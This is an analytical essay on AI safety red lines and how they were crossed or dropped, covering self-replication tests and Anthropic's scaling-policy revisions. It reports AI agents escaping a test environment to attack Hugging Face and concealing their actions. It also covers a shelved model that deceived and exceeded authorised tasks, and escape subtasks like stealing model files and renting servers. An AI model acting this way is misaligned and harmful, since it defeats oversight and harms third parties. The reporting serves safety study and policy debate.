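A more detailed test followed in April 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench. It divides replication into smaller jobs, such as renting computing power, stealing a model's files and keeping a copy running. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, it did so in only nine groups. Models could rent servers and steal files behind simple defences, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they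 were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

By February 2026 Manheim thought AI was "so far over this line it's hard to see it". His main evidence was Claude Opus 4.6's success on Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. Doing AI research is a different ability from copying oneself, so the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, although a model that can do a good deal of an AI researcher's work would probably find the Fudan task easy.

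Whether AI has crossed the red line on self-replication as of 2026 depends on what the line forbids. By the end of 2024, systems could copy an unprotected model on request. By spring 2025, they could do many of the separate tasks involved in escaping. The Global Call's organisers cited forecasts about something harder, replicating and spreading across the internet.

Advocates are still drawing this line, though some have reworded it. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign declaration collecting signatures in 2026, says AI systems "must not be designed" so that they can self-replicate, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. A rule about design applies to what developers do and does not require anyone to find an escaped copy. But Meta and Alibaba presumably did not design their models to replicate. The ability came with general skill at using computers,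 so a developer could produce a model that replicates and still deny breaking the rule.

### Manheim's inventory and independent action online

Manheim listed three lines that he thought AI had already crossed: self-replication, help with chemical weapons, and independent action online. In each case, in his view, people had assumed that everyone would notice when the capability arrived and that something would then change, but companies released it and people argued about definitions afterwards.

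The argument about chemical weapons went much as Manheim described, even among his own readers. One commenter said that no chatbot could replace controlled ingredients, expensive equipment and laboratory skill, and noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had spent about $30 million on a single facility in the 1990s. Another thought the equipment would cost only thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. They were partly discussing different scales of attack, since the first commenter accepted that a small budget might be enough for an assassination but not for mass murder. A third suggested a harmless experiment to settle the general question of how much AI helps novices, in which a graduate student from another field would have a month or two to make a mouse glow in the dark with an AI model's help. Manheim conceded that no public measurement shows when AI began to help novices with biological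 weapons, and that AI might not be able to do so in practice yet.

His account of online autonomy is about AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. He wrote that people who proposed red lines once treated independent action online as clearly unacceptable, or at least as something that needed intensive human monitoring. By early 2026 companies were selling it. "No agentic access" had become access with mitigations, and the debate was about which permissions an agent should have and how to monitor it. Users could also turn the mitigations off. One coding tool had a setting, called "yolo" for short ("you only live once"), that removed both the requests for approval and the protective barrier around the agent.

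Manheim cited a Reuters report on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an example of the result. The site had exposed the agents' private messages, the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners and over a million credentials. The harm was real, but it came from missing security controls on a site its makers had built hastily with AI, and did not require any agent to do anything wrong.

It is less clear that anyone had formally drawn a line against AI agents going online. Manheim cites no statement that did. The Global Call mentions AI's growing autonomy as a worrying trend, and the Beijing statement forbids autonomous cyberattacks that do serious damage, a much higher line. The rule against online access seems to have been mostly a shared assumption among people who worried about AI. That may help explain why AI crossed this line with so little notice, since nobody could point to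 a written rule that a company had broken.

The assumption looks wiser after the summer of 2026, when agents attacked real computer systems. A rule against online access might have given more than a year of warning. But it would also have banned products many people find useful, and it might not have prevented the worst incident, which began in a supposedly closed test environment.

### The incidents of 2026

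In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a swarm of agents that coordinated through an unauthorised message board. People at first disagreed about how serious this was. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported calls for more transparency, and the FBI declined to comment.

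OpenAI's explanation changed over the following weeks. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, which their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. The main cause was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the company considers this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found. OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way out and how far OpenAI's safeguards extended during internal tests. Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot".

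*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists further disclosures in September. On 10 September Anthropic described how people had repeatedly got around its safeguards, for purposes including cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI reported further safety breaches by its models on 16 September. Two days later Google said that Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. The Australian prime minister then revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by the end of the month OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These cases were still under investigation, so the total does not show how many were serious.

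Some commentators denied that the breakouts were a loss of control. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, argues that they reveal flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. On this view, a company gave powerful agents hard tasks in a badly secured environment, and the agents behaved as such systems do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, go further and blame the company's oversight. They worry that talk of uncontrollable AI makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and distracts from ordinary legal liability.

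The critics were targeting the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had set up a year earlier. The panel accepts much of their criticism. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it says the default interpretation of the incident is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned by the possibility that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict a severe case, but it also does not think that stopping this incident proves people can keep control of more capable agents.

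These explanations are compatible. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. OpenAI had a strong reason to prefer the security explanation, since a security problem is easier to fix and less frightening to customers, but it still moved away from that explanation after investigating. That makes the case for misaligned behaviour fairly strong. It doesn't weaken the argument about corporate responsibility, since a company can be liable for what its agents do, whatever the cause.

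The incident also came close to the Beijing statement's line on autonomous cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on their own, but the line also requires "serious" damage, and whether the attack caused that depends on how one measures it. Without that condition, the line would have been easier to apply here but would also have covered many trivial intrusions.

### The reaction, and whether earlier lines affected it

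The reaction was much larger than after any earlier crossing. Around 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must improve AI models more slowly. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. By Millar's account, Amodei also thought that AI was already misaligned enough to cause catastrophic damage and lacked only the capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. The US Senate was considering a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would make developers build systems that people can slow, pause or turn off.

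Governments reacted too. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which leaders from about 20 countries signed, mentions systems that evade test safeguards and gain unauthorised access to real computers. Two days later, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Between 128 and 135 leaders raised AI at the General Assembly, depending on the count. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the higher figure and reports that three leaders did so in 2017.

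There is some evidence, though not proof, that earlier red lines had prepared people. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Beijing statement in 2024, was co-chairing the UN panel when the incident happened. He commented that researchers had long warned of the three conditions that came together in it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In their joint call, the leaders also asked for an international institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". This is close to what red-line campaigners had been asking for, although crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting rather than a ban.

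But the link is weak. The panel could publish its assessment about two months after OpenAI's disclosure because the General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, and a standing group of experts could have done that without any published red lines. The declaration that governments and companies later signed in Paris lists the earlier initiatives that laid the groundwork for it, including a set of commitments by AI companies and the leaders' call, but not the Beijing statement or the Global Call. Diplomats tend to cite other diplomats, so the omission doesn't prove that they had never read either document.

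Millar argues nearly the opposite, that decades of warnings about extinction have drawn money and regulation away from the harms AI already causes. He calls existential risk "a fervent call to inaction", because people who worried about the end of the world could regard each actual incident as minor by comparison. If he is right, a high red line dulls the reaction to incidents more than a low one does, because everything short of it looks tolerable. But he does not show that governments would have regulated present harms more strictly if nobody had mentioned extinction. Companies' commercial interests, which he also describes, could explain much of the inaction.

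Manheim's fear that people would grow numb to serious events doesn't fit the September reaction very well. Perhaps the crossings had not numbed people, or perhaps most of those who reacted had never heard of the earlier lines. The reaction could also have been even stronger without those lines.

Nobody can know which of these is true, because we can't observe what would have happened if advocates had kept quiet. Too much also happened at once. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, days before Amodei's essay, and the disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all came within about a week and a half. Interviews with the officials who drafted the leaders' call could establish whether any of them had a red line in mind, but not what they would have written without one.

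### The deadline for governments

By early December, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments had signed several texts about AI safety, but none was an agreement on red lines.

The most detailed promises came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies promise to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This resembles one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on AI that people cannot shut down at once, but no one has banned systems whose shutdown mechanisms might fail.

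*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits. It also reports that the French Center for AI Safety, which helped launch the Global Call, thought the declaration was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc counted six countries among the signatories, while the Dutch government's page lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan.

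The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a global ban, had made only a narrow agreement. After a summit in Washington in September, they said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). At the Security Council that same week, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had warned that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An incident channel could help after something goes wrong, but it doesn't commit either country to stop at any point.

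The UN's special summit on AI safety met in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Secretary-General António Guterres asked there for independent oversight and a framework within a year. Xinhua reported that the summit's own call to action mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, where many countries lack the computing power to build or test AI themselves. Participants also asked for support for an international initiative to keep advanced models under human control. A Finnish minister said the summit had heeded the leaders' call from September, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development*.

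Developers signed a further set of pledges that became public in early December. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes ten principles for responsible AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The pledges do not bind any government.

If states meet Guterres's request, a framework will exist by late November 2027, nearly 11 months after the Global Call's deadline. Over those months, AI capability would grow between six and seven times if it doubles every four months, and about threefold if it doubles every seven. The framework might still contain no red lines, since Guterres asked for shared understanding, credible evaluation and openness about incidents.

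The Global Call's deadline may not have been a mistake. Campaigners often choose an early date to create urgency, and by late 2026 far more governments were discussing loss of control than when the campaign began. But the organisers had justified the date with forecasts of when AI might become dangerous. If they simply move it to 2027, critics could describe them the way Manheim described the officials at the reservoir.

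### Response, dispute and silence

AI systems crossed the computing threshold and the line on online autonomy with little reaction. Self-replication led to a dispute about definitions, and the 2026 incidents led to both a dispute and a large response. The deadline is harder to classify because governments responded to the danger but did not reach the agreement that advocates had asked for.

Precise wording did not predict a response. The computing threshold was the most exact of the five lines and had almost no effect. People responded most strongly when agents attacked a named company and their developer admitted it, even though no published red line described that event exactly. This supports the view that actual incidents persuade people better than test results. However, the incidents were also the most recent crossings by AI systems and involved the most capable systems, so any crossing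 in the autumn of 2026 might have attracted more attention than one in 2023 or 2024. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

| Line | Who drew it, and when | What happened | Main dispute | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^23 operations | The Future Society, 2023 | Public models were already above it | Whether a low threshold is a false alarm | No known change by developers; critics cite it as alarmism | Silence |
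| Self-replication | Scientists in Beijing, March 2024 | Two models copied themselves in a laboratory, December 2024 | Whether copying unprotected files on request counts | A more detailed test, but no known restriction | Dispute over definition |
| Independent action online | A shared assumption; no clear author or date | Companies sold agents with online access | Which permissions and safeguards are enough | Access with mitigations that users can turn off | Mostly silence |
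| Loss of control | Several groups; the closest rule is Beijing's on cyberattacks, March 2024 | Agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, disclosed July 2026 | Rogue models, flawed tests or corporate negligence | Calls to slow down, a Security Council meeting and the Paris Declaration | Response, with a dispute over definition |
| Agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | The Global Call, September 2025 | No agreement on red lines by early December 2026 | Whether AI needs global governance at all | Voluntary promises, a US–China incident channel and a request for a framework within a year | Partial response |

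## What happened when companies reached thresholds they had set for themselves

The scientists who met in Beijing had no power over the companies whose models later copied themselves, but a company that sets a threshold for its own models can add safeguards, delay a release or stop training. The records of such companies show whether people keep to a red line when they have the power to enforce it. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published the first policy to set such thresholds and has since explained where it failed.

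### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to protecting a model with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), once the model passed a capability threshold. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It also required better protection against model theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need.

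Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this promise always had an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was looser and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

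Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped to force its own staff to build safeguards on time and to prompt other companies to write similar policies. It also saw each threshold as a chance to persuade other companies and governments to act, while adding its own safeguards and publishing its evidence. Advocates who draw red lines hope for much the same.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that followed. California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. But the persuasion mostly failed, partly but not only because of politics.

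### The biology threshold

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model was unable to help a novice build a biological weapon. It had not found that the model could. Nine months later Holden Karnofsky, who by then led the work on Anthropic's policy as an employee, wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

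This is the zone of ambiguity, a term Anthropic uses itself, since its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge.

Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial that randomly assigned some participants to get a model's help, but describes the results as ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. If a trial takes eight months and capability doubles every four, the best models will be four times as capable as the one tested by the time it ends. The delay matters most when the result is reassuring, because a finding that last year's model gave little help is weak evidence about this year's. A finding that it gave a lot of help would still be alarming.

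The next biology threshold is becoming hard to judge too. In early 2026 Anthropic ran a trial with experts to measure how much Claude Opus 4.6 helped them. The model helped slightly less than its predecessor had and still made errors serious enough to ruin the resulting protocols. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than it would have liked, partly because restrictions on sensitive information limit what the company knows about likely attackers.

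As a rule for Anthropic's own conduct, the biology threshold worked fairly well. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on these subjects better than they would have without the policy. The main defence is a set of classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Engineers had to fit these filters into products without making the products slow or expensive, and other staff had to deal with legitimate customers whose requests the filters blocked. Karnofsky thinks people with other priorities cooperated because the company had publicly declared this a goal.

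The security half of ASL-3 is a weaker example. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop on 14 May 2025. It had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but the new version excluded sophisticated insiders generally. Karnofsky thinks it would have been unrealistic to protect models against such employees in the time available. He may be right, but Anthropic still loosened its own standard in the month it had to meet it.

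The threshold did much less to persuade anyone outside the company. Anthropic concedes that its internal uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company can add safeguards to its own product because it isn't sure the product is safe, but governments usually want evidence that the danger is real before they restrict a whole industry. Anthropic had no conclusive evidence.

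### A threshold decided by survey

Under the same policy, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It had planned to use automated tests to show that a model was below this threshold, but by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for that to work.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
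|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times at best with standard tools, 427 times with experimental ones |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Small research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 66% |
| Fixing hard software bugs (a test for a lower threshold) | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |

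The tests in the last row were largely inconclusive, because the model narrowly failed a test for a lower threshold but passed most of the tests for the higher one.

The decision therefore rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. Of the five who did not answer "unlikely", three thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of better tooling, and two thought it already could. Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help, so Anthropic had a reason to ask them what they had meant. It reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

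METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a more serious problem than the follow-up questions. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The wording may also have influenced their answers, since the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

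METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure, but thought employees might be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. It also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, partly because of evidence that could not have existed on the day of release, since the model had by then been public for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

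In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz accepted the decision to release the model but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

Crossing this threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it was containing the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, but not to pause. Anthropic published such a report anyway. It therefore had fairly little to gain from deciding that the model had not reached the threshold, which makes the weak survey less suspicious, though it had far more to lose from crossing higher thresholds.

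### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing that report, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which contains no commitment to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. Security against state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation. The policy also requires Anthropic to regularly publish Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models.

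Anthropic replaced the threshold about an entry-level researcher with a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of AI progress into one. The new wording is defensible because AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, as METR pointed out when it later reviewed the decision on Claude Opus 4.6. But the change also removed the lower threshold just as Anthropic's models were approaching it.

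Anthropic's official reason for dropping the pause is that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, spent about a year pushing for the change. His own reasons go beyond competition and apply to anyone deciding where to put a red line.

Karnofsky had seen a nearby threshold focus people's effort while distant ones did not. Meeting ASL-3 was difficult but possible. People generally took ASL-4 and above to require protecting models from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing this within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do it that quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply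 soon. He compares this to a 5-kilometre race, in which an ordinary runner will go faster by trying for a personal best than a world record. In 2024 he had wanted tripwires to be near and their safeguards to be difficult, and he now added that the safeguards must be achievable.

Thresholds with serious consequences for a company also distort its assessment of risk. If finding that a model has crossed a line would halt the company, everyone involved has a motive to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

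His most damaging argument is that there may be no right place to draw the line. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single line could come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risk and late enough to give a campaign for global action a realistic chance. Developers lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. Few people will believe advocates who draw the line when safety can no longer be shown, but by the time danger can be shown, companies will already have been taking the risk for a long time.

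Karnofsky opposed a binding promise to pause alone for the same reason. He argued that Anthropic would have to stop when it first believed its models were dangerous but could not convince others, and that the pause would "mostly be seen as crying wolf". Competitors would be encouraged and would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. But he thinks pausing alone could make sense in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document.

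No leading company has paused, so this prediction is untested. Karnofsky also works for a company that would have borne the cost of a pause. That cost makes a pause more convincing than an ordinary warning, and Williams and Freund think one would have been a credible signal and might have prompted others to act. The prediction was probably more accurate in February 2026 than it would have been in September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress and the heads of rival companies endorsed the idea.

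The argument against a single line also relies heavily on biology, where experiments take months and the decisive one would be unethical to run. The period of doubt may be much shorter for other dangers. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents produced within days the kind of evidence that a laboratory trial had not produced in months. But that evidence came from an actual attack, and a red line is supposed to prompt action before one happens.

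### Trust after the change

Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had promised to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company with admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise, but complains that people had relied on that promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another employee, Evan Hubinger, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the sceptic evidently hadn't read them.

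Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, agrees that he and his colleagues made the old one sound much firmer than it was. Mowshowitz now thinks "intending" is the right word for anything in the policy, and that outsiders must decide how far they trust Anthropic's leaders.

The promise may have done harm while it was still in force. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, said Anthropic's staff had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to hard regulation. Thomas replied that the intention was the opposite, to try out rules that governments could later adopt. The laws that followed give each of them some support. They build on the companies' policies, but mostly by requiring developers to publish their frameworks, which is much weaker than requiring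 them to stop.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little to the risk. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to leave one in place that nobody will honour. They still fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent. They also think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can solve the problem.

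Mowshowitz also quotes Chris Painter of METR, who worried that without binary thresholds, danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Painter compared this to boiling a frog. This is a good reason to keep some lines even if their exact positions are arbitrary.

Critics were still citing the broken promise nine months later. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the dropped commitment, and that the statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The statement is poor evidence of how much trust Anthropic lost by dropping the commitment, because the signatories included accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and are unlikely to have objected to losing a pause.

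### The new threshold, met by expectation

In the prospectus for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the new threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus. On 2 November, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

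These statements are compatible. Under the policy at the time, Anthropic met the threshold if it observed or expected a doubling in the pace of progress across its models, and AI plausibly accounted for a substantial part of that speedup. Counting expected doublings gives more warning, because the research behind a faster trend is finished before test scores reveal it. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them.

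METR came closer than any other outsider to checking whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Because the interval includes the threshold of 2, the measurement cannot show whether Anthropic is above or below it.

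In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers cannot easily judge for themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

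The policy that Anthropic abandoned in February would have required security good enough to stop state-backed thieves for a model that reached roughly this threshold. Karnofsky was therefore right that the promise would soon become very burdensome, and the critics were right that Anthropic dropped it before that happened. The company now plans more modest measures, such as keeping records of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for threats, and testing its models' alignment more systematically.

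On 12 November Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had already concluded from the October version of the prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

### OpenAI shelves a model

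In one case, OpenAI kept to its own standards. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

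This standard was easier to keep than a promise to pause. OpenAI could see the bad behaviour in its own tests, so it did not have to predict what terrorists might do with the model. It could fix the problem by training a better model, without waiting for competitors or governments. The delay seems to have lasted weeks rather than years. OpenAI also had a strong commercial motive to keep the standard, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer and customers were unlikely to want another model that exceeded its instructions.

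The case still counts against the view that companies always abandon a safety standard once it works against their interests. It is less reassuring about models that companies use internally, because the most serious misbehaviour in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI had never released, and a standard for releases would not have prevented it. The case also does not show how people would react to a pause meant as an alarm, because OpenAI was not asking anyone else to stop.

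### What advocates can take from this

Anthropic could act on the biology threshold while still in doubt because it needed nobody else's agreement. An advocate with the same doubt has to persuade someone, and "nobody can show that this model is safe" is a much weaker argument when the listener has not accepted that developers bear the burden of proof. If advocates want a line that works even when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it, they probably have to get that burden of proof accepted before a model reaches the line.

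Companies and advocates have different conflicts of interest. A company has a motive to demand strong evidence before finding that its model has crossed a line that would cost it money. An advocate who has warned about the same line looks better if the model has crossed it, and may be tempted to accept weak evidence. Both have reason to want the judgment made by someone with no stake in the answer. METR comes fairly close, but it depends on companies for access, and Anthropic could decide how much of the evidence METR published.

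Anthropic lost trust because it withdrew its own promise. Advocates break no promise when a company crosses a line they drew, so the anger at Anthropic is weak evidence about whether they lose trust when their red lines are ignored. They might lose trust in a similar way if they had pledged to oppose any company that crossed the line and then did nothing.

The record is most useful for deciding what advocates should demand when AI systems reach a red line. Anthropic built better filters and OpenAI held back a faulty model, and each could do so alone within months, so advocates can reasonably press a single company for similar measures. Neither company has shown that it would stop for years while competitors continued. Advocates should demand a long halt, or security that can withstand a hostile state, from governments, because Anthropic has already said in writing that it will not promise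 either alone.

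## Lines tied to a prepared response

Anthropic was able to switch on its biology safeguards while still unsure that it needed them, because its staff had already built them. Most advocates who draw a red line name a capability without preparing a response, and people start arguing about what to do only after AI systems have that capability. Some proposals keep the red line but call for the response to be prepared before AI systems reach it. If these proposals work, advocates could draw a line at a low level of capability without people ignoring it when AI systems reach it.

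### A ladder of responses

One approach is to ask for little at a low line and more at each higher one. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as the risk grows. Companies' own policies already work roughly like this, as METR's policy director explained in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). For example, a model that can help novices make biological weapons requires security against criminal hackers, while one that can automate AI research may require security against states.

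Here is how a ladder might look for self-replication. The rungs are only an illustration.

| Rung | What the AI system can do | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy its own unguarded files on request and start a working copy | The developer reports the result and runs harder tests. The regulator starts hiring inspectors and drafting orders for the higher rungs. |
| 2 | Do every separate step of an escape in a closed test, such as stealing guarded files and passing identity checks to rent servers | Inspectors check the developer's security. The developer keeps the model off the open internet and does not publish it for download. |
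| 3 | Carry out a whole escape without help, against a replica of the developer's real security | The developer stops training and using the model until inspectors agree that it can contain it. |

The models in the Fudan experiment reached the first rung in December 2024, so under this ladder Meta and Alibaba would have had to file a report and run harder tests. The argument over whether copying unguarded files counts as self-replication would have mattered much less, because reaching the first rung doesn't imply that anything has escaped. The models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested in spring 2025 were partway to the second rung.

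A ladder also helps with lead time. Suppose a halt takes 24 months to prepare and four months to carry out, and capability doubles every four months. A single line has to allow for all 28 months, or seven doublings, so it has to be set at 1/128 of the dangerous level, where hardly anyone would take a demand for a halt seriously. With a ladder, preparation starts at 1/128 and the halt can wait until capability reaches half the dangerous level. This works only if the first rung requires the preparation itself. If it requires only a report, the company can file one and nobody will be ready to halt when capability reaches the top rung two years later.

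The main objection to ladders is that progress can stop at any rung. Lawmakers can cite a reporting rule as proof that they have acted, and companies will usually prefer it to anything stricter. The record so far supports the objection, since the laws that followed the companies' policies mostly require disclosure, and Anthropic turned its more demanding promises into recommendations. Companies may also be unable to reach some of the higher rungs. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The laws are new, though, and legislators who began with disclosure may still go further.

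Advocates could reduce the danger by asking for one law that sets all the lines and their responses, so that the higher lines take effect without another vote. People who think the highest line is decades away should expect it to burden them little, and Karnofsky and Painter think sceptics can accept if-then commitments for the same reason. But the sceptics may try to repeal the higher lines once they turn out to be close.

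Choosing the rungs is also hard. Companies that METR advises often ask Painter whether a test measures any risk beyond what a search engine already makes possible, and which tests can stand in for each threshold. They also ask whether they have the resources for the security. Some frontier companies have fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean taking the whole team off its research. Requirements that are a middle rung for Google could therefore force a start-up to halt its research.

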